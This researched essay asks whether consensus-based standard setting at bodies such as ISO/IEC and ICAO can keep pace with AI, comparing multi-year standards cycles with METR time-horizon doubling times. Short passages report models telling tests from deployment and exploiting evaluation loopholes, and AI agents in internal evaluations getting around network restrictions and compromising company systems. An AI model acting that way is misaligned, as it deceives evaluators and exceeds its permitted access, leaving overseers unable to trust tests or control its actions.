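# Can consensus-based international standard setting keep pace with AI?

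## What international standards are and what keeping pace would mean

An international standard is a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics, meant for repeated use, that many countries agree on through a recognised body. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the format of the machine-readable lines in a passport, the phrases that pilots and controllers use over the radio, and thousands of less visible things. The bodies that write them need agreement among states or national committees, which usually takes two years or more. Some of these bodies now also write standards for artificial intelligence, where developers release frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day) several times a year. Whether this process can keep pace with AI depends a good deal on what "keeping pace" means.

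### Standards and consensus

ISO/IEC's *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) reproduces the usual definitions from Guide 2, a vocabulary maintained by the standards organisations ISO and IEC. Guide 2 defines a standard as a set of rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus, approved by a recognised body, and aimed at the best order attainable in a given setting. Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. It requires that no important group among those concerned maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, and that the people running the process have tried to take every view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

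The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) leave each committee's leaders to judge how much opposition is too much. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail they can record the objection and carry on, and the objector can appeal. Later in the process, national bodies vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the national bodies that have signed up for the committee's work) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, leaving out abstentions. A fairly small group of countries can therefore block an ISO standard, though a single country cannot. If thirty national bodies vote, all of them participating members, a draft passes with seven votes against (23 per cent) but fails with eight (27 per cent), even though the other 22 are in favour.

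Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that "international standard" has no agreed definition, and that some scholars use it broadly enough to include rules from business consortia and open-source communities. They keep to the narrow sense, which is also the one that matters for a question about consensus.

### The bodies and their votes

Three of the main bodies are agencies of the United Nations, so their members are states. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), keeps its Standards and Recommended Practices, or SARPs, in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. *Making SARPs*, by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, is a short guide to them. A Council of 36 states adopts SARPs on behalf of all 193 members. The standards are binding only conditionally, because Article 38 of the Convention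 requires a state either to comply or to notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. This duty does not extend to Recommended Practices, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes Recommendations on topics from video compression to telephone numbering. Companies and universities work alongside states in its study groups, but only states decide on texts with regulatory consequences, and a Recommendation is not binding until a country adopts it into national law. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), by contrast, oversees binding treaties on ship safety and pollution. Its member governments can amend the treaties' technical rules by a two-thirds vote, and an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object.

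ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of national standards bodies, some public and some private. Each country has one member and one vote. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, ISO covers nearly everything else, and a joint committee handles information technology, including AI. Their standards are voluntary.

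CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC follow the same pattern for Europe, except that larger countries' votes weigh more. Once the members approve a European standard, every national body must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Companies can still choose whether to follow the standard, at least formally.

### How a voluntary document acquires force

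Many standards that are voluntary on paper are hard to avoid. *Standards for Global Markets* (Büthe, 2010) explains that compliance is legally optional until a standard becomes the technical basis for a law or regulation, which is common and becoming more so. Malaysia's electrical regulations, for example, make standards compulsory for 31 categories of household appliance, according to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*.

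The European Union has a softer version. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a harmonised standard in support of a law, and a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show compliance another way, usually at greater cost and with less certainty. The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, relies on this arrangement.

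Commercial pressure can also lead companies to follow standards. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets a standard and then show the certificate to customers, and a large buyer can demand one from all its suppliers. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) urges governments to write standards into their own purchasing too. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that pressure from buyers will be as strong for AI as it has been elsewhere. Buyers of general-purpose models are spread over every sector, so a developer may have no dominant customer whose demands it has to meet.

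Trade rules are the last route. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, member states should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. The exceptions are broad: a government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and in practice governments do diverge. Still, the agreement gives international standards a status that an industry code lacks. A standards body that dropped consensus to save time would put that status at risk, because the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade has set six principles for deciding whether a standard counts as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

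### Standards that connect and standards that limit harm

How much outside pressure a standard needs depends on its purpose. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, use game theory to distinguish two situations. In the first, a coordination problem, everyone gains from doing the same thing, and which option they choose matters less. For example, once neighbouring railway lines have settled on a gauge, no company gains by laying track of a different width. Firms want such connection standards and often write them without prompting from governments.

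Standards that limit harm to others tend to have the structure of a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. In a hypothetical example, two developers can each run a safety test that costs the tester 3 and brings both of them a benefit of 2, because fewer accidents increase public trust in the whole industry. If both test, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If neither tests, each gets 0. If only one tests, that developer gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. Each developer does better by 1 if it skips the test, whatever the other does, so both skip it and end up worse off than if both had tested. A written standard does not change those payoffs, but a law, an insurer or a customer that insists on the test might.

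Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical or technological effects from the effects that one government's policies have on people elsewhere, as when companies outside the EU end up following EU rules. Many AI standards address both by offering a safety or risk framework that several jurisdictions can share.

Most AI safety standards aim to prevent harm rather than to make products work together. AI models from different companies seldom need to connect, and Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for connection standards for advanced AI. Most of the effort has gone into making AI safer and aligning national rules. Adoption has been limited, as the theory would predict. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and learned that some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, but that this was the exception.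 Their case study was fairness in language models, so the finding may not apply to every hazard, but it is consistent with a broader count. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 AI codes, guidelines, standards and similar programmes. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance, according to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), which Marchant wrote.

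### The pacing problem

Marchant is the main source of the term "pacing problem", which refers to the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The term goes back to a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State, which led to the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter, Marchant argues that the gap is widening because computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially for decades, while legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to react.

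In one of the chapter's examples, which involves no exotic technology, the US Congress wrote its clean-up requirements for polluted areas around a particular ozone standard. It made no allowance for that standard changing, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit it periodically. The problem was less that Congress was slow than that it fixed in the text a number that was bound to change.

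Wallach and Marchant write in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* that regulators can fail in two ways. Either they have no suitable rule in place when a technology begins to affect people, or they rush through a rule that is obsolete almost immediately.

Standards were first proposed as part of the answer to slow regulation. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) argued that no traditional regulatory system could keep up with AI, and that "soft law" would have to fill the gap for a while. Soft law means expectations that governments cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, best practices and private standards. It appealed to Marchant because people can adopt and revise it relatively quickly. Six years later, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) listed the time it takes to develop standards as a pacing problem in its own right. In that report,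 Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, complained that ISO and IEC had taken four to five years to develop their standard on AI risk management.

The two views do not quite contradict each other, since Marchant was comparing standards with legislation, and a standard can be finished sooner than a statute and still be late. But at least one of the standards cited in the 2019 paper missed its due date. The paper listed fourteen AI standards in preparation at the IEEE, a large engineers' association, all due by the end of 2021. The one on algorithmic bias became IEEE 7003-2024.

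### Three meanings of keeping pace

People who say that standards cannot keep pace with AI may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

In the plainest sense, keeping pace would mean publishing standards as often as developers release models. Standards bodies don't do this and probably won't start. ICAO typically needs about two years to get from an initial proposal to adoption, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. States and airlines then need time to apply the result, so the full standards cycle, from the proposal to the date the standard takes effect, is longer than the drafting. But there seems to be little reason to want a new standard for every model. Standards are meant for common and repeated use, and companies and auditors would find it hard to rely on a text that changed every few months.

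Durability, unlike frequency, is about whether a standard's text stays valid while the models change. A body can publish too rarely and still produce durable texts. For example, ISO/IEC (2004) published Guide 2, the vocabulary that defines "standard" and "consensus", in November 2004, and a review confirmed the same edition in February 2026. One edition in 21 years is a very low publication rate, but it has done no harm because the text has stayed valid.

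A vocabulary is an easy case. It is harder to say whether a text about AI can last and still have substance, and a lasting standard is worth having only if it still leads someone to do something useful. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to evaluate and reduce its risks and to document its data. A new model does not make those duties outdated, but the duties do not specify which tests the model should pass.

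The remaining complaint is about response time, the interval between the discovery of a new hazard and the date on which a rule about it applies. If testers find that a newly released model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, a standard that arrives three years later has failed, however well drafted. A body's average speed is a poor guide to its response time, which depends on whether it has a fast route for emergencies and whether its members will use it. ICAO's two-year timeline, for instance, can be shorter or longer depending on the priority of the proposal.

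Wallach and Marchant describe two failures, one of response time and one of durability. Avoiding them does not require a standards body to match the pace of model releases, so the number of models released per standards cycle is not enough to determine whether standard setting is keeping pace with AI.

### Who has a say, how the rule is made, and whether it works

Faster procedures usually involve consulting fewer people, or consulting them fewer times, which raises the question of whether the resulting rules are legitimate, meaning acceptable to those they bind. Political scientists commonly distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected have a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the rule solves their problem. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which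 depends on whether the rule-making process is open, fair and accountable.

The standards bodies are open to criticism on input. Benedict (2015), in *Global Governance*, observes that the scientific and professional bodies that set standards are not based on democratic representation or equal participation. Graz, in *International Standardisation and Corporate Democracy*, similarly argues that standards bodies work largely outside democratic institutions and that opportunities to take part are biased. ISO's rule of one vote per country does not solve this, because the vote belongs to a national body, and the experts behind it are mostly people whose employers can spare them.

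The standards bodies have a better case on throughput, and they rely on it. They circulate drafts, answer comments, record objections and hear appeals. These steps take months, which can count against a standard on output if the hazard is already doing damage. ISO and IEC partly allow for this by advising national bodies to give the public at least sixty days to comment on a draft, or fewer if a safety, health or environmental problem is urgent.

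## How much AI changes during one standards cycle

A standard that takes two years to agree is based largely on what its drafters knew when they began, and knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test with questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with tools. If ICAO had received a proposal for a standard in January 2025, on its usual timetable it would still not have adopted the standard by November 2026.

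Some of that gain may come from the tools. Test scores are also an awkward measure of speed. The share of right answers grew about ninefold between the two dates, while the share of wrong answers fell from 92 to 26 per cent, a factor of 3.6, and neither figure is a better measure of the rate of progress than the other. Scores also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they must eventually level off even if models keep improving. Comparing AI progress with a standards process that runs for years requires a measure without that ceiling.

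### METR's time horizon

The best-known candidate measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time (geometric mean) of their successful attempts. Each model then tries every task six times, using software that lets it run code and take many steps. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is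 50 per cent. METR also calculates a horizon for 80 per cent, which is shorter.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on its own, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

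Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

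METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to a 40-hour week takes a little over four doublings in 15 months, which is also one every three to four months. This check is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

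The doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196.

These figures are uncertain, partly because METR had human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. That is somewhat reassuring, because a comparison with the standards cycle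 depends far more on the doubling time than on any one model's horizon. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR has used three versions of its tasks in 20 months, and it outgrew the second within about four months. A standards committee that had picked the best available test in March 2025 would have seen it replaced twice before the standard was ready.

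### How often new models appear

The table lists models from Anthropic and OpenAI since April 2025. Dates up to May 2026 show when METR published a measurement, which can be weeks after a model's release. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, before METR published its measurement.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3, o4-mini |
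| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| November 2025 | | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex |
| April 2026 | | GPT-5.4 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |

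The list leaves out Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which METR had not measured by May, and GPT-6 Astra. With those included, each company released at least ten models in 20 months, or one every two months. At that rate, each would release about a dozen models during a two-year cycle.

Even specialist testers struggle with this schedule. METR takes at least one to two weeks to complete a full time-horizon measurement, and it skips some models. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks.

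The doubling time is a better guide to how much AI changes than the number of releases, because releases vary widely in size. Opus 4.6 had more than double the measured horizon of Opus 4.5, while other releases barely increase it.

### The growth formula

If a measure doubles every *d* months and a cycle lasts *T* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over the cycle. The next table gives this factor for the range of doubling times above and for the round figure of four months that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI insurance, uses. The 24-month column corresponds to ICAO's typical time from proposal to adoption, and the 48-month column to the four years or more that ISO and IEC took to develop their AI risk management standard.

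| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Long-run rate as of August 2025 | 11 times | 120 times |
| 6.5 months | Models since 2019, January 2026 estimate | 13 times | 170 times |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 48 times | 2,300 times |
| 4 months | Round figure | 64 times | 4,100 times |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | 102 times | 10,300 times |

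Because the growth is exponential, doubling the length of the cycle squares the growth factor. A four-year process therefore spans much more than twice the growth of a two-year one.

Standards also remain in use for years after adoption. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a text that took two years to write can rest on seven-year-old evidence by its first review, and on nine-year-old evidence if a revision takes another two years. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's most advanced language model was GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs but do little else. At one doubling every seven months, seven years means 12 doublings, or growth of about 4,000 times.

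If a four-month doubling time continued for another seven years, 21 doublings would turn a horizon of one working week into one of about 40,000 working years, which is too implausible to treat as a forecast. Committees can also take in new evidence until the final draft goes to a vote, so the figures give an upper limit on how stale the evidence is. The real lag depends on how willing members are to reopen settled text.

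### What the measures leave out

A model with a time horizon 64 times longer is not necessarily 64 times more capable, let alone 64 times more dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius, so nobody can properly say how big an improvement was.

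METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, the instructions are clear, and a computer can score the result. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress in programming and mathematics but cautions that this may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November update included some work of this kind, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier.

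The gap looks wider still inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam's extrapolation for the best models in September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for real research tasks at OpenAI. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index, so it is not a METR measurement. The ratio drops to 33 when Naam compares like models with like. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

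These are serious objections to using time horizons to predict when AI will replace researchers, but weaker objections to the claim that AI changes a great deal within a standards cycle. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its own agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The estimated success rate on real work thus doubled in seven months, less than a third of a two-year cycle.

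The success rate that matters for risk depends on how a model is used. Someone using a model to break into computers can try again after each failure, so a model that succeeds half the time, or even a tenth of the time, may be quite dangerous. A hospital that lets a model adjust drug doses needs it to be right nearly always, but METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks. Some hazards have little to do with task length. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such help might consist of a few good answers to short questions, so a standards body could miss it even while tracking time horizons closely.

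### When growth makes a requirement obsolete

A requirement goes out of date when something its drafters assumed stops being true. That can happen quickly or never, whatever the doubling time.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold is based on the assumption that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a reasonable guide to what the model can do. That was fair while developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. One of these, inference-time scaling, lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and it has brought particularly large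 gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, and then let it use 50 times as much computation on each hard question. The model may then solve problems it could not solve before, but the presumption still would not apply because the training total would be unchanged. Legislators can let a regulator change the threshold, but lowering it would bring in many weak models and still leave out computation used after training.

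The threshold has become less accurate but still has some use. Bengio and colleagues also find that more training compute continues to improve models, so a high total is still a sign of a capable model. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model built around this kind of extended reasoning, in September 2024, about six weeks after the AI Act came into force. This change of method weakened the assumption behind the threshold, and no growth formula could have predicted when it would happen.

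Capability growth can also directly invalidate an assumption behind a rule. A rule requiring developers to test a model before release assumes the model will behave much the same way in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Testing still makes sense, but passing a test is weaker evidence than it was when the drafters wrote the rule.

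A duty to report incidents holds up better because it is defined by harm rather than by how a model works. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents. They describe how the worst cases escalated from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A 2022 rule requiring companies to report serious harm to a person would have covered the later cases without amendment, even though the models were quite different.

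Incident reporting assumes that companies recognise incidents and that the reporting duty covers them, and recent events tested both assumptions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. The agents were also under evaluation, so a duty limited to products on the market might not have applied. Disclosure was still useful, because after OpenAI's announcement Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation records and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth.

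### Slowing AI instead

The growth formula depends only on the ratio of *T* to *d*, so slower AI development narrows the gap just as faster standard setting does. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the cycle from 24 months to 12 reduces growth per cycle from 64-fold to eightfold. Keeping the 24-month cycle but lengthening the doubling time to eight months has the same effect.

The idea has some support inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their most advanced models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. But the first step Anthropic and OpenAI committed to was giving outside evaluators better access, which does not by itself slow development.

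Amodei went further and announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week halt to all progress everywhere would cut growth over a 24-month cycle from 64 times to about 50 times. A three-day halt would cut it to about 63 times.

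Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This may allow more time to respond than the training delay does, because it keeps a newly discovered hazard away from the public while someone works out what to do about it. But the pause binds only Anthropic, and its rivals can keep releasing models.

A slowdown large enough to help a two-year process would have to include the other leading developers and probably more than one government. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow itself but not its competitors, and that Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely. Fewer parties would need to agree than the 193 member states of ICAO, which is an advantage, but each would give up much more than a signatory to a technical standard usually does.

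## How ICAO amends its aviation standards

Unless AI development slows a great deal, narrowing the gap between AI and standards means shortening the standards cycle, which requires knowing how long each step takes. ICAO's procedure is useful to study because ICAO publishes the dates of its main steps. ICAO manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) and related procedures. Amendments to the annexes normally pass through the same bodies in the same order, whether they add a new part or change a definition.

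### One amendment, step by step

An amendment starts when a state, an international organisation or ICAO itself identifies a problem. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, decides whether to put the problem on its work programme and normally gives complex subjects to a panel of experts. The panel works on a draft in meetings and by correspondence. The draft goes to the Commission only after the panel's members reach consensus, as IFATCA explains.

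The Commission begins with a preliminary review, which normally covers only controversial points. ICAO then sends the draft to member states and international organisations in a "State letter", and they usually have three months to comment. ICAO's staff analyse the replies, the Commission settles the text in a final review, and the Council adopts it.

After adoption, states have three months to register disapproval. ICAO allows one more month before the amendment becomes effective and legally part of the annex. The amendment normally becomes applicable about four months later, on a November date common to all annexes. From then on, states must comply or notify ICAO of any differences.

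Amendment 25 to the helicopter part of Annex 6, which covers aircraft operation, is a modest example. It updates flight plan definitions to suit a new system for sharing flight information. A panel on air traffic management produced the draft, and ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 25 to Annex 6, Part III* (2024) gives the dates of the later steps.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
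| Preliminary review by the Commission | 29 November 2022 | |
| State letter asking for comments | 29 December 2022 | 30 |
| Final review by the Commission | 2 November 2023 | 308 |
| Adoption by the Council | 18 March 2024 | 137 |
| Effective date | 22 July 2024 | 126 |
| Applicability date | 28 November 2024 | 129 |
| Total | | 730 |

The longest gap is the ten months between the State letter and the final review. If states had the usual three months to reply, about seven months presumably went on analysing the comments and waiting for a suitable session of the Commission.

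### What the two years cover

ICAO usually says that it takes about two years to get from an initial proposal to adoption. IFATCA gives the same figure, but it also says that the time from preliminary review to applicability is roughly two years. Amendment 25 took two years, almost to the day, from preliminary review to applicability.

The two counts are easy to confuse, but they give different totals. Amendment 25 took nearly 16 months from preliminary review to adoption. If ICAO's count also applies to this amendment, the panel had only about eight months to prepare the draft, and the cycle from proposal to applicability took about two years and eight months.

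Both counts exclude the time before anyone makes a proposal and most of the work of putting the standard into practice. For Amendment 25, ICAO estimated that states might need one to two years to change their regulations and issue guidance to inspectors. Operators that chose to use the new information services might need two to five years to upgrade their systems and train staff. Adding two years for the steps from first proposal to adoption gives a total of four to seven years before routine use by those operators.

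ICAO also limits each annex to one amendment per calendar year, under a standing resolution of its Assembly, the periodic meeting of all member states. A text that just misses the November date may therefore have to wait a year, even if nobody objects to it. The United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* reprinted the resolution with proposed changes in 2022.

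### Consensus on top of a vote

Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, two-thirds of the Council can adopt an annex, so 24 of the 36 members are enough and consensus is not required. The text then goes to all 193 member states and takes effect unless a majority (97) disapprove. ICAO treats a state that does not reply as not disapproving, a form of tacit acceptance.

According to Bolt Flight's online guide, *ICAO Amendment Process*, a majority of states has never disapproved an amendment. Low participation helps explain this. Only 63 states replied to the consultation on Amendment 25, so even if all of them had later registered their disapproval, they would have fallen short of a majority and the amendment would still have taken effect.

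A state that dislikes a standard has the simpler option of notifying ICAO under Article 38 that its own rules differ. This notice is separate from any disapproval, and a state can file it even if it raised no objection earlier. ICAO sorts differences into three categories: national rules that are stricter than the standard, rules that reach the same end by other means, and rules that are less protective or do not exist yet. It passes the notices on to other states so that airlines and pilots know what to expect. The system depends on states filing on time, and ICAO describes their record on this as "not entirely satisfactory".

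ICAO therefore seeks consensus in practice, although its formal rule is to vote. Article 38 helps explain why this practice survives, since the Council can outvote a state but cannot make it comply. Standards exist mainly to create uniformity, and a standard from which 60 states depart does little to achieve it, so it makes sense to spend time persuading states before a vote.

Seeking agreement mostly lengthens the panel's work and the time between the State letter and the final review, since neither has a fixed end. The periods after adoption are about the same length however much states agree. Even if everyone accepted a draft on first reading, the ordinary procedure would take about 11 months: three for comments, four until the effective date and four until the applicability date. Amendment 25 took 24 months.

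### Remotely piloted aircraft

The panel's work can take far longer than eight months. In April 2005 the Commission asked ICAO's Secretary General to consult states about unmanned aircraft. Two informal meetings followed, in 2006 and 2007, and the second concluded that there was no specific need for new SARPs at that early stage. ICAO's *Progress Report on Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Work* (2007) likewise found "no urgency or clear basis" for amending the existing ones.

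The Commission nevertheless decided in April 2007 to set up a study group, according to Cary's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015). Cary ran ICAO's programme on these aircraft, which a pilot flies from a separate station. A first package of standards, including a definition of these systems, became applicable in November 2012. Cary called it "the tip of a complete regulatory framework", according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *ICAO Developing Regulatory Framework for UAVs* (2012).

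In 2014 the Commission replaced the study group with a full panel. The panel aimed to deliver standards on airworthiness, operations and pilot licensing in 2018, and standards on air traffic management and collision avoidance in 2020. AIN's *ICAO Panel Will Recommend First UAV Standards in 2018* (2015) reported that ICAO expected the whole set to take a decade or longer.

Cary counted 18 of ICAO's 19 annexes that would need amendment to cover remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS), all except the one on units of measurement. For the rules on operators, which became Part IV of Annex 6, the RPAS panel had to consult about 15 other ICAO panels and expert groups. The consultation took eight rounds between July 2017 and September 2021, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. The panel agreed on the text in August 2022.

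ICAO announced in April 2024 that its Council had adopted Part IV. Part IV became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. That was 19 years and seven months after the decision to set up the study group.

The formal procedure of review, consultation and adoption took about 20 months, less than a tenth of the total. About seven years had passed before ICAO created the panel, and the panel then took another eight to agree on Part IV. After adoption, states and industry had two years and eight months to prepare. They had even longer for the rules on the radio link between pilot and aircraft. The Council adopted those rules in March 2021 with the same applicability date, according to ICAO's *Introduction to the First Version of Annex 10, Volume VI* (2023).

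Disagreement caused only part of the delay. Drone technology was immature in 2007, and ICAO concentrated on international flights under instrument flight rules. National authorities could regulate domestic drones during those 19 years, so some rules were in place.

In March 2026 ICAO was still finalising provisions on air traffic management and on how remotely piloted aircraft detect and avoid others, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"*. A document from the Council of the EU (2026) lists a first amendment to Part IV for adoption at the ICAO Council's spring session that year, about eight months before Part IV applied.

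### Two faster decisions

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. At a safety conference in February 2015, ICAO's members recommended a standard for airlines to track their aircraft every 15 minutes. The Council adopted it in November, nine months later.

The flight tracking standard was easy to accept. ICAO's *States recommend new flight tracking performance standard* (2015) explains that airlines could use whatever technology and procedures they thought suitable. The standard covered only commercial aircraft above 59,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) with more than 19 passenger seats, according to AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015). Aviation Today (2018) reported that most major airlines could already comply by the time it applied.

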